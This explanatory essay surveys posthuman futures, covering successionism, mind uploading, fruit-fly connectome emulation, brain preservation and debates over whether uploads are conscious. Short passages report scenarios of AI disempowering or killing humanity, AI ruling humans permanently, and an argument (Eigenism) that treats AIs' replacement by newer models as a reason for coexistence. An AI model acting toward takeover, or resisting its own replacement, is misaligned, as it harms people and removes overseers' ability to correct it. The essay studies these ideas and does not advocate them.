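# Posthuman futures: moving human minds into other bodies, and whether humanity should survive, change or be replaced

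## Which futures are under discussion, and where did they come from?

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities far exceed those of anyone alive today. None exists yet. For about a century, scientists and philosophers have argued about whether people could become posthuman by rebuilding their bodies or moving their minds into machines, and whether humanity might instead build posthumans from scratch, as artificial intelligence. Such beings could take humanity's place in shaping the future, and whoever does is humanity's successor. Much of the argument is about who that should be, if anyone, and what would happen to everybody else.

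Those are two questions, and people often answer one while thinking they have answered both.

### The successors and the humans they succeed

Four kinds of successor come up often. Enhanced humans keep a living brain but have altered genes, or machinery in place of parts of the body. An upload is a mind produced by running a working model of a particular person's brain on a computer. A merger joins human brains to AI so closely that they work as one mind. AI built from scratch is not modeled on any particular person. Uploads and AI are both digital minds, which run on computers, but an upload starts with a person's memories.

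This difference divides people who look like allies from outside. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley who hope for a posthuman world reject successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, succeed humanity even if humans die out. They want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres, a hostile critic of both camps, usefully splits the programme into two steps: create or become a posthuman species, then replace humanity with it. Torres calls accepting the first step but not the second the "coexistence view", and thinks it hopeless because posthumans would have no use for biological humans and would want the resources they consume. This assumes something about what posthumans would care about, and they might have reasons other than usefulness to keep humans alive.

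Biological humans might flourish, living well and keeping a real say in their own affairs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who expected superintelligent AI to help humanity escape dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

Humans might also survive without power. Dean Ball of OpenAI describes one route in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard. Suppose a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than any human competitor. Human managers then only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong reason to stop directing it. If this happens across the world economy, humans lose their primacy in it without anyone attacking them. Ball leaves open whether the machines would then treat people generously. The Nation's *The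 “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* predicts another route, in which the very rich upload themselves and keep everyone else out.

A third possibility is that biological humans dwindle by choice, as people give up their biological bodies or stop having biological children, until few or none remain. Some successionists seem to want something like this peaceful ending. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans but are open to a digital species replacing humanity.

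In another group of futures, humans die by violence or disaster. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intention was a state's, another institution's, an individual's or the AI's own. In the first three cases people do the killing, and there may be no successor. Extinction through AI is therefore different from succession by AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that civilization could also outlast the biological human species through its descendants or other successors, although its own risk assessment assumes that extinction would end those prospects.

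### Bernal's two humanities

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal described most of these outcomes in 1929, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. He imagines a physiologist who breaks his neck in an accident and must choose between his body and his life. Bernal thought only the brain counted, so in his account surgeons keep it supplied with blood and connect its nerves to instruments. He then imagines this operation as a normal stage of life. People would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the flesh, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love-making, before having the operation and being retrained. They would emerge as brains in short rigid cylinders, with eyes that looked into telescopes or microscopes and limbs they could exchange to suit the job.

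Surgeons who could wire a nerve to a machine could also wire it to another brain, and Bernal expected groups of connected brains to come to function as a single organism that outlived its members. He thought synthetic parts would eventually replace the brain's own cells without interrupting consciousness.

Bernal thought most people might not go through with the change, just as more fish stayed in the sea than ever came out of it. But past aristocracies had either fallen or seen their advantages spread to everyone, which suggested that an altered minority might not stay separate. He thought that scientists, technicians and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might be the exception, because they would keep moving ahead and their altered bodies would form a barrier that no earlier elite had. Science's need for outside recruits and workers and scientists'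 loyalty to the rest of humanity stood in the way, but Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken. He gave the whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

Bernal never settled on one fate for the other nine-tenths. In one chapter he has the race split into "humanizers", who develop a balanced human life, and "mechanizers", who grope beyond it. In another the old human line dwindles away, perhaps leaving a curious relic. In the last chapter, the altered beings might reduce the numbers of the rest in self-defence, or they might move into space and leave the Earth as a "human zoo", so well managed that the people in it do not know they are being observed. The even chance is unreliable because it rests on analogies and on a guess about how science would fare under a future Soviet state. The endings have lasted better, though Bernal himself admitted that imagining the bodily changes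 had filled him with distaste.

### Transhumanism, and the other posthumanism

Bernal thought humanity would probably split, but the biologist Julian Huxley wanted the whole species to advance together. Huxley's *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015) popularized the word as the name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", with man "remaining man". His programme is milder than Bernal's and doesn't involve new bodies. Huxley asks for better education, handsome towns, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development.

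Huxley also promises an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human who lived hundreds of thousands of years ago. It is hard to see how people could change that much and remain what they were. Huxley, who called for "quality of people, not mere quantity", was a committed eugenicist, and some critics still see transhumanism as a revival of eugenics.

The word "transhumanism" has since come to mean the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. Transhumanists call someone who has gone beyond those limits "posthuman".

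Scholars in the humanities use "posthumanism" mainly to mean a criticism of humanism, the picture of the human being as a rational, self-governing creature who stands apart from the rest of nature and above it. They argue that people are the product of forces and relationships they do not control, including relationships with other species and with their own tools. Donna Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) uses the cyborg as an ironic figure for breaking down the line between human and machine, not as a proposal for altering bodies. N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), criticizes the idea that the body is only a shell for the mind. That idea is a large part of why uploading sounds like survival, so from Hayles's point of view, a transhumanist who hopes to live on as software is still too much of a humanist. In the dispute over who should inherit the future, "posthuman"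 has the transhumanist sense instead.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

By the late twentieth century, discussion had moved from surgery to computers. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a summary written for a mailing list, reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec described AIs as humanity's "mind children" and thought that those in space would leave the Earth alone for some time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for merging with the machines.

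The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected a war over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines of godlike intelligence. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), de Garis asked who or what would be the dominant species on the planet and called for a world conference on the question. A later paper by de Garis, *The Artilect War*, divides people into three camps by their attitude to artilects. Cosmists want to build them, as the next step in evolution and almost as a religion. Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might come to see humans as pests. The third camp, called "Cyborgs" in the paper and "Cyborgists" in the interview page *Hugo de Garis on AI*, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hope this will end the conflict, since artilects would have no humans left to threaten if everyone became one. Terrans see little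 difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and count both as enemies.

The war starts because Terrans can win only before artilects exist, so they have to strike first. Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm. De Garis estimates that billions would die by extrapolating from three data points: the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million).

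The estimate of the artilect's powers is also an extrapolation. De Garis estimates that the brain has 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections that signal at up to 10 bits a second, for a total of 10^16 bits a second. A handheld machine that stored one bit on each atom could process 10^40 bits a second, a trillion trillion times as much. These figures measure raw speed, which de Garis concedes will become intelligence only if neuroscience shows how. He expected one-bit-per-atom storage by about 2020, but no one has yet built such a handheld machine.

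De Garis usually ended talks by asking the audience to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe humanity out. The results ranged from about 60/40 in favour to 40/60. People who choose to attend a talk on artilects are a poor sample of the public, and the yes-or-no vote had no option for the Cyborgs' position. De Garis was also divided, feeling both awe at the machines and horror at the war.

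### Which combinations people have proposed

Writers have hoped for or warned against most pairings of a successor with an outcome. The table includes both hopes and warnings, and a dash marks a pairing that none of these writers discusses.

| Successor | Biological humans flourish | They survive without power | They dwindle by choice | They are killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced humans | Bernal: "humanizers" live full lives beside "mechanizers" | Bernal: Earth becomes a "human zoo" | Bernal: the old line shrinks to a relic | Bernal: the altered cut back the rest |
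| Uploads | The "coexistence view", which Torres describes and rejects | The Nation: the rich upload and shut out the rest | Torres: obsolete humans die out, by a route left open | — |
| Mergers | *Why They Disagree*: AI draws humanity into something larger | — | de Garis: in the Cyborgs' hope, everyone becomes an artilect | de Garis: in the Terrans' fear, Cyborgs and artilects overpower humans |
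| AI built from scratch | *Why They Disagree*: AI protects humanity from other threats | *The Silent Consensus*: markets end human primacy | *Reframing AI Loss of Control*: some successionists want replacement without destruction | Critch and Tsimerman: AI leads to the death of all or almost all |

"Dwindle by choice" is the least exact of these labels, because only the Cyborgs plainly choose to dwindle. In Bernal's version, the old human line ends as a side effect of people choosing, one at a time, to have longer lives and better senses.

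### Five stances

The table covers possible futures, and people's preferences about them fall roughly into five stances. We need to say what each stance is about, since the same person may welcome uploads but be appalled by AI.

People who want to preserve humanity want humans to stay biological and stay in charge. De Garis's Terrans hold this view, and Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, seems to hold it too. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported that he told an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor" that AI could be "just a tool for us". Bernal predicted that there would be such people in every age. He called them "very sane reactionaries" and expected the consequences of what humans had already done to carry them along anyway.

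To enhance humanity is to want people themselves to become more than they are, whether as Huxley imagined it or as the Cyborgs do.

Sharing the future means coexistence, in which biological humans last alongside posthumans or digital minds. *Eigenism* (2026) argues for coexistence on the grounds that humans and AIs are both vulnerable. Humans age and die, while AIs face replacement by newer models and the loss of the computing power they run on. Both would therefore benefit from a community that looks after its members and restores dormant minds when it can. This argument is strongest when the parties need each other, and it has to explain why a much stronger partner would keep needing the weaker one.

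People who accept replacement expect it to happen or think it is not worth fighting, but they don't consider it the best outcome. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large lab who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. The builder called this "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying. Humans would survive but no longer be in charge. Critics now call planning for such a transfer "handoverism". The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject it, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the labs have a workable alternative other than not building superintelligence.

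People who welcome replacement think it would make the world better. The successionists Vox describes see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold the machines back. In practice, accepting replacement and welcoming it are hard to separate. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts ideologies that present replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable, and of these only inevitability is a reason to accept replacement without welcoming it.

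A person may hold several stances at once or move between them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either start up digital intelligence and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or work out how to merge with it. The Nation compares this with a later statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Altman may have changed his mind, or he may think that merging is how people avoid replacement.

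It is less clear which future Elon Musk favors. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main program. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this post as approval of machines replacing humans. But Musk also co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly so that people could keep up with AI by merging with it.

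## How could a human mind get into another body, and how far has the work come?

The three main proposals are to transplant the living brain into a new body, to replace its parts with artificial ones while it keeps working, and to scan it and run a copy on a computer. Most recent progress has been on copying, and that work has been limited to animals with very small brains.

### Moving the living brain

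Bernal's surgeons kept the brain and discarded the body, and a few real surgeons have tried something similar. In 1970 the neurosurgeon Robert White transplanted a rhesus monkey's head onto another monkey's body, and the animal lived for several hours. According to ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), the heads in White's operations could move their eyes and mouths but never controlled their new bodies, because White had severed the spinal cords.

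The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero thinks surgeons can now rejoin a severed spinal cord. In the summer of 2026, he and colleagues in Moscow reported cutting the spinal cords of three pigs midway along the back and treating the cuts with a surgical sealant. All three pigs stood again and walked unsteadily. But a head transplant would have to join cords from two different bodies, at the neck, rather than two ends of the same cord. Grégoire Courtine, a specialist in spinal rehabilitation in Lausanne, says no existing technology could do this.

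A robotic body would need the same nerve connections, plus machinery to keep the brain alive. The Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to develop artificial bodies in stages. Its roadmap called for a robot body controlled by a person's mind by 2020, a robot body housing a transplanted human brain by 2025, an artificial brain carrying a human personality by 2035 and a hologram-like body by 2045. The first two dates have passed. Paralyzed people have moved robotic arms using brain implants, which is a small part of the first stage, but nobody has put a human brain into a machine.

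Brain implants are the part of this technology that works today. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes Neuralink's N1, which has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain. At the time of the report, three people with quadriplegia had received the implant and were using it for an average of 6.5 hours a day, for tasks that included moving a computer cursor. In one of them, some threads pulled back after surgery. An implant like this lets a brain operate more devices, but it doesn't move the mind into another body. Its electrodes also sample very little of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so merging a brain with AI would take far more than an improved N1.

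### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

The roboticist Moravec described in the book *Mind Children* (1988) an operation that would move an awake patient's mind into a computer. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves as those cells do. The patient can press a button to have the program take over from that layer. The surgeon adjusts the program until the patient notices no difference when pressing the button, then makes the switch permanent, removes the unused tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, and a computer controls the body through the surgeon's hand. The surgeon lifts its hand out, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up connected to a new one.

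Philosophers care about this story because there is no obvious moment at which the patient dies. The procedure is harder to engineer than copying a dead brain. Both require working out what every cell does, but the surgeon also has to keep an enormous number of live connections running between the remaining tissue and the computer.

Current work focuses on replacing brain tissue with new living tissue. The biologist Jean Hébert, who joined the US health research agency ARPA-H in 2024, hopes to renew the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, by grafting in young tissue a little at a time. He points to patients with slow-growing tumors in language areas who kept speaking, apparently because other parts of the brain took over. New tissue would not contain whatever the old tissue stored, so the grafts would have to be added slowly enough for the rest of the brain to compensate. If this worked,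 the patient would have a younger biological brain. Nobody has replaced a working area of a human brain with an electronic copy.

### Scanning the brain and running a copy

An upload relies on a brain emulation, a working model of the brain. To make one, researchers first record as much of the living brain's activity as they can, so they can later fit and check the model. After death they fix the brain with chemicals, remove it and cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, thousands of times thinner than a hair. An electron microscope images every slice. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

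A connectome can't run by itself, so researchers have to add rules for when each neuron fires and how its connections strengthen or weaken with use. They then run the model and give it a body, feeding in signals from the senses and turning the output into movement. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) lists the options for a person revived this way as a biological or robotic body in the physical world, or a virtual body in a virtual world.

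Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces what causes a mind's outputs, from a simulation, which only matches the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. In 2014, the biotech executive Martine Rothblatt proposed "mindclones", conscious software avatars of particular people. These would have the same problem if their makers worked only from a person's records.

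### What the fruit fly work has achieved

In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the points where neurons connect. The same month Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working model built on it. All the neurons in the model have the same properties. Each one adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time, and fires when its voltage climbs from −52 to −45 millivolts. When one neuron fires, it changes the input to the next by *s* × *n* × 0.275 millivolts, where *n* is the number of synapses between them and *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them.

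Only the wiring and the synapse counts in that formula were measured. Software predicted the signs from the microscope images. The researchers used a single value, 0.275, for the whole brain, which they chose by adjusting it until stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons drove a known feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. Real synapses differ in strength for reasons other than their number, and real neurons are not identical. The model also leaves out learning and neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that makes a hungry fly respond differently from a full one. Even so, Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of its predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, and 91% were right.

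In March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, repeated that percentage in a much bigger claim, that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, wrote that it had "91% behavior accuracy" and called it "a real uploaded animal". The company's video showed a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to clean off virtual dust, and eating. But *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, traces the 91% to Shiu's 164 tests. Those tests scored the earlier model, which had no body, on two kinds of behavior, so the 91% doesn't measure how well Eon's fly behaves.

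Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the system more carefully. The engineers had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensations to the brain model, reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies, using other researchers' methods, then move the legs. The engineers chose some of the conversions by hand. They call the visual activity in the video "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

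So the brain model selects one of a few behaviors, and the body carries it out. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. This seems right, so the video can't show whether the connectome is doing anything useful. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, told The Transmitter for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

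Neuroscientists also complained about missing documentation. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that without published details nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by Carboncopies, a group within the brain emulation community, called Eon's approach "Science by Press Release". Accounts of the training also differ. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to connect brain and body, while Eon describes hand-chosen conversions and controllers trained by imitation. In March, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the code for this connection, which was the new part of the work. By mid-October, according to Троицкий вариант, the company had still released only technical notes and videos.

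Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached the connectome of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, to the virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The fly walked, even though a worm's nervous system did not evolve to control legs. Realistic movement can therefore come entirely from the training, so a walking fly proves little about the connectome attached to it.

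In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published a better map, which shows the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Unlike the 2024 map, it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles. People soon made demos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" after finding that most of the demos with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

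In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with a scrambled brain that Eon's critics had wanted. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, they simulated a female fly's brain and nerve cord from a map of 172,433 neurons, using Shiu's settings and no training. They connected the simulation to the NeuroMechFly body and released it in nine arenas with 32 odor sources, many of them behind walls. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. A network that kept each neuron's number of connections but shuffled its partners reached 18%. When the team replayed the successful fly's leg commands with the senses switched off and the starting direction rotated, the fly reached 2%.

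This is the best evidence so far that a fly's wiring carries behavior, but the wiring did less than the 95% suggests. Minnick and colleagues wrote the steering rule by hand, so that the fly compares the odor on its left with the odor on its right and turns. The connectome supplied one number to that rule, which set how strongly the fly approached or avoided an odor. The real wiring gave 1.41 and the shuffled wiring 0.11. A constant worked as well as the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning about smells. When the team disabled that region and fixed the number at 1.44, the fly found every odor source in a test arena.

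The team also tested 15 pathways with known functions, and seven behaved as they do in the animal. Some failures point to what the map lacks. For instance, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate its target, because in a living fly the two also have an electrical connection that the map does not include. In the model, about two thirds of the cells that encode smells fired in response to any odor, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly.

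Minnick and colleagues had to add learning separately, by writing a rule that weakened certain synapses whenever they applied a punishment signal. The trained flies turned away from the odor, but they also turned away if the punishment came with no odor. They learned to associate the odor with the punishment only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of the value that the map implied.

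### From a fly to a person

The table gives the distance to larger brains, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the fly maps brought up to 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
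| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord, both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter, about a millionth of the brain | About 100 neurons with one probe |

Even the worm's nervous system has not been fully simulated. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but one of the most detailed models covers only 136 of its neurons and one kind of crawling.

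The last two columns present different problems. Mapping is slow and expensive, but a dead brain stays still, and using more microscopes will speed up the work. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. All of these figures could fall a great deal.

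Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can record single neurons only to a depth of about 1.5 millimeters, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse. Anyone emulating a mouse or a person would therefore have to work out what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Nobody can do this reliably yet, even in a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to do so in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity. Januszewski and Jain report a first step, a preliminary dataset with both measurements from the same zebrafish.

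Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. The big mouse-brain mapping projects under way in 2025 each aimed to map 10 cubic millimeters, or 2 to 3% of the brain, over five years.

### Preserving brains in the meantime

Someone who dies before any of this works could have their brain preserved in the hope that it will work later. Sam Altman paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that plans to offer this. Its method preserves the brain with aldehydes, the kind of chemical embalmers use, then replaces the water with a sort of antifreeze so that the tissue cools into a glass without forming ice.

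Two results in 2026 made it more likely that a brain's structure can survive preservation. Formosa Deportiva reports that Aurelia Song, Nectome's co-founder, preserved whole pig brains well enough for researchers to trace their connections. The team must start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping, so they would have to be present at a planned death. Greg Fahy and colleagues preserved rabbit brains without aldehydes, and found no ice damage in samples of human cortex treated the same way. The tissue shrank badly but recovered when they rehydrated it.

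It is less clear that the structure contains the memories. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked more than 300 US physicians how likely it was that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for a future revival. The median answer was 25.5%, though physicians are not specialists in memory. The same group also surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025), and their median estimate of the chance of building an emulation from a preserved brain was about 40%. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections, but they disagreed about which details matter. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* describes the same dispute over a 2010 proposal by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth to scan preserved brains with electron microscopes. Critics objected that the scans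 would record no molecular information. If the strength of a connection depends partly on its molecules, such a scan would miss part of the memory.

### Why AI will probably arrive first

Most people who have studied the question expect human-level AI before human uploads. The neuroscientists in the 2025 survey gave median dates of about 2045 for an emulated worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons thinks the first human emulation might come sooner, by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but only if someone first succeeds with a much smaller brain. That date has a margin of error of 20 to 50 years.

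In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on digital minds, respondents thought that human emulations, if they ever came, would probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds do. They reasoned that machine learning systems already exist and companies are improving them, whereas emulation projects have a poor record. One respondent said the Human Brain Project, a European program that ran from 2013 to 2023, had missed its goals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

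The respondents also expected AI to speed up emulation, and AI already traces most of the neurons. Uploads might therefore follow AGI by years instead of generations, though probably not immediately. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for cells to grow, tissue to harden and microscopes to image a whole brain, and it would probably test the process on mice before destroying a person's brain to scan it. Uploads could come before AGI if AI development halted for a long time or spending on emulation matched spending on AI, but neither looks likely at the moment.

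Andregg's case for uploading is that people who run on computers could keep pace with superintelligent AI. This works best if uploading comes first. Otherwise, AI built from scratch will already have had years to shape the world, and it will probably need less computing power than an emulation, which has to reproduce a brain's biology as well as its thoughts. Uploading could still let people live much longer and perhaps take part in what comes next. People who have their brains preserved now are also relying on whoever is in charge in the future, human or AI, to want to revive them.

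## Would the transferred mind be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Suppose a company scans a preserved brain and runs the model, and the upload reports that it feels fine and remembers its wedding. The report would prove very little, because an accurate model of someone's brain will say what that person would have said on waking, even if it feels nothing or is someone else.

The transfer could fail in two ways. The machine might have no conscious experience, or the transfer might create a new conscious person with a dead person's memories.

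### The replacement argument

Philosophers usually call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. Functionalists think a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of, so they expect a good enough brain emulation to be conscious.

The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) It uses an operation much like Moravec's, in which surgeons swap a patient's neurons for silicon chips one at a time:

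1. Each chip turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the neuron it replaces. The parts of the brain therefore go on affecting one another exactly as before, and the patient's behavior never changes.
2. Suppose that the finished brain, which is all chips, has no experiences. The patient was conscious at the start, so consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way.
3. It is very unlikely to have vanished suddenly.
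4. It is very unlikely to have faded.
5. So the brain made of chips is probably conscious, and its experience stayed the whole time.

If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron with a chip would end a whole field of experience, and surgeons could switch that experience on and off by swapping the two. Any particular tipping point would be arbitrary. Chalmers adds that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this, and that surgeons could replace the critical neuron a few molecules at a time, which would again raise the question of where consciousness vanishes.

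The case against fading depends on Joe, a patient halfway through the replacement, who is watching a basketball game. He praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and a throbbing headache. If his consciousness had half faded, he would really be experiencing a tepid pink, a distant rumble and a mild twinge. Joe is sincere and reasons as well as ever, yet he would be wrong about nearly everything he feels and could never find out. Some brain-damaged patients make a similar mistake, insisting that they can see when they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

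This would show only that the chip brain has some experience. To show that it has the same experience, Chalmers imagines that a person sees red where their silicon duplicate sees blue. The series of brains between them must include two that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in the person's head as a backup, with a switch. Each time the surgeons flipped the switch, an apple would go from looking red to looking blue, or back, but the person staring at it would notice nothing.

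Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find this absurd, because introspection might miss a real change in experience. The person is also bound to report no change, since the backup does exactly what the original tissue did. According to Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers once thought this argument was the stronger of the two but now prefers the one about Joe.

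### Ways to resist it

John Searle is the best-known opponent of the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. The person follows the rules to match shapes, and so produces good written answers to questions in Chinese. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle concluded that a computer following a program understands nothing, and that minds depend on what brains can physically do, as digestion depends on what stomachs can do.

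Functionalists usually reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook. Chalmers extends the replacement argument to a case like Searle's. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, then gradually reducing the number of people, with those who remain taking over the extra jobs and keeping records on paper, until one person is left. If the pattern of causes has survived, the argument implies that the system of person and paper is conscious, although the person does not share its experiences. Readers who find this absurd can conclude instead that an earlier step in the argument is wrong.

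Searle also described what the operation might be like for the patient, who feels himself going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that it sees a red object. Unlike Joe, this patient knows what is happening to him but can't say so. Chalmers answers that nothing in the head could produce the patient's new belief that he is going blind. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle cannot attribute the belief to the chips. This seems right, so an opponent does better to defend Joe's situation as possible or to deny that it arises.

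Ned Block defends it. According to Mogensen, Block thinks something is wrong with Joe, because the processes Joe uses to inspect his own experience are misfiring badly. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because all his parts are performing their functions, but he and Block disagree about whether that is enough to make Joe healthy.

Mogensen offers a way to deny that Joe's situation arises. The argument depends on Joe definitely having some experience, vivid or dim. Suppose that the experience of the game just is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern never turns into a duller one, so Joe never has a duller experience. But it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity, because there is no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being a brain. In the middle of the operation, it is therefore indeterminate whether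 Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. This means he never definitely has a dim experience that he is wrong about, and no single chip takes him from definitely conscious to definitely not conscious.

Accepting Mogensen's reply means accepting that there can be no fact about whether someone is feeling anything. That is hard to believe about a headache, though perhaps no harder than believing that paperwork could be conscious. The reply also removes only an objection to the view that consciousness needs neural tissue, and gives no reason to hold that view.

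### Life, chemistry and computation

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A chip that copied a neuron's signals would leave out much of what the neuron does. Brains also have continuous electromagnetic fields, chemicals that diffuse freely between cells, and processes that depend on exact timing. A digital computation depends only on the order of its steps, so running it faster or slower doesn't change what it computes. Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is* reports Seth's further point that neurons fire partly for metabolic and chemical reasons that silicon can't easily reproduce.

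Chalmers's argument can answer part of this objection because it concerns only systems that duplicate the brain's organization. If no chip can do a neuron's job, there is no such duplicate, and the argument isn't refuted. But someone deciding whether to upload needs to know whether the argument applies to the actual machine. The fly model described earlier gave every neuron the same properties and left out neuromodulation. If a human emulation were built that way, the replacement argument would give no reason to think it was conscious, however well it talked.

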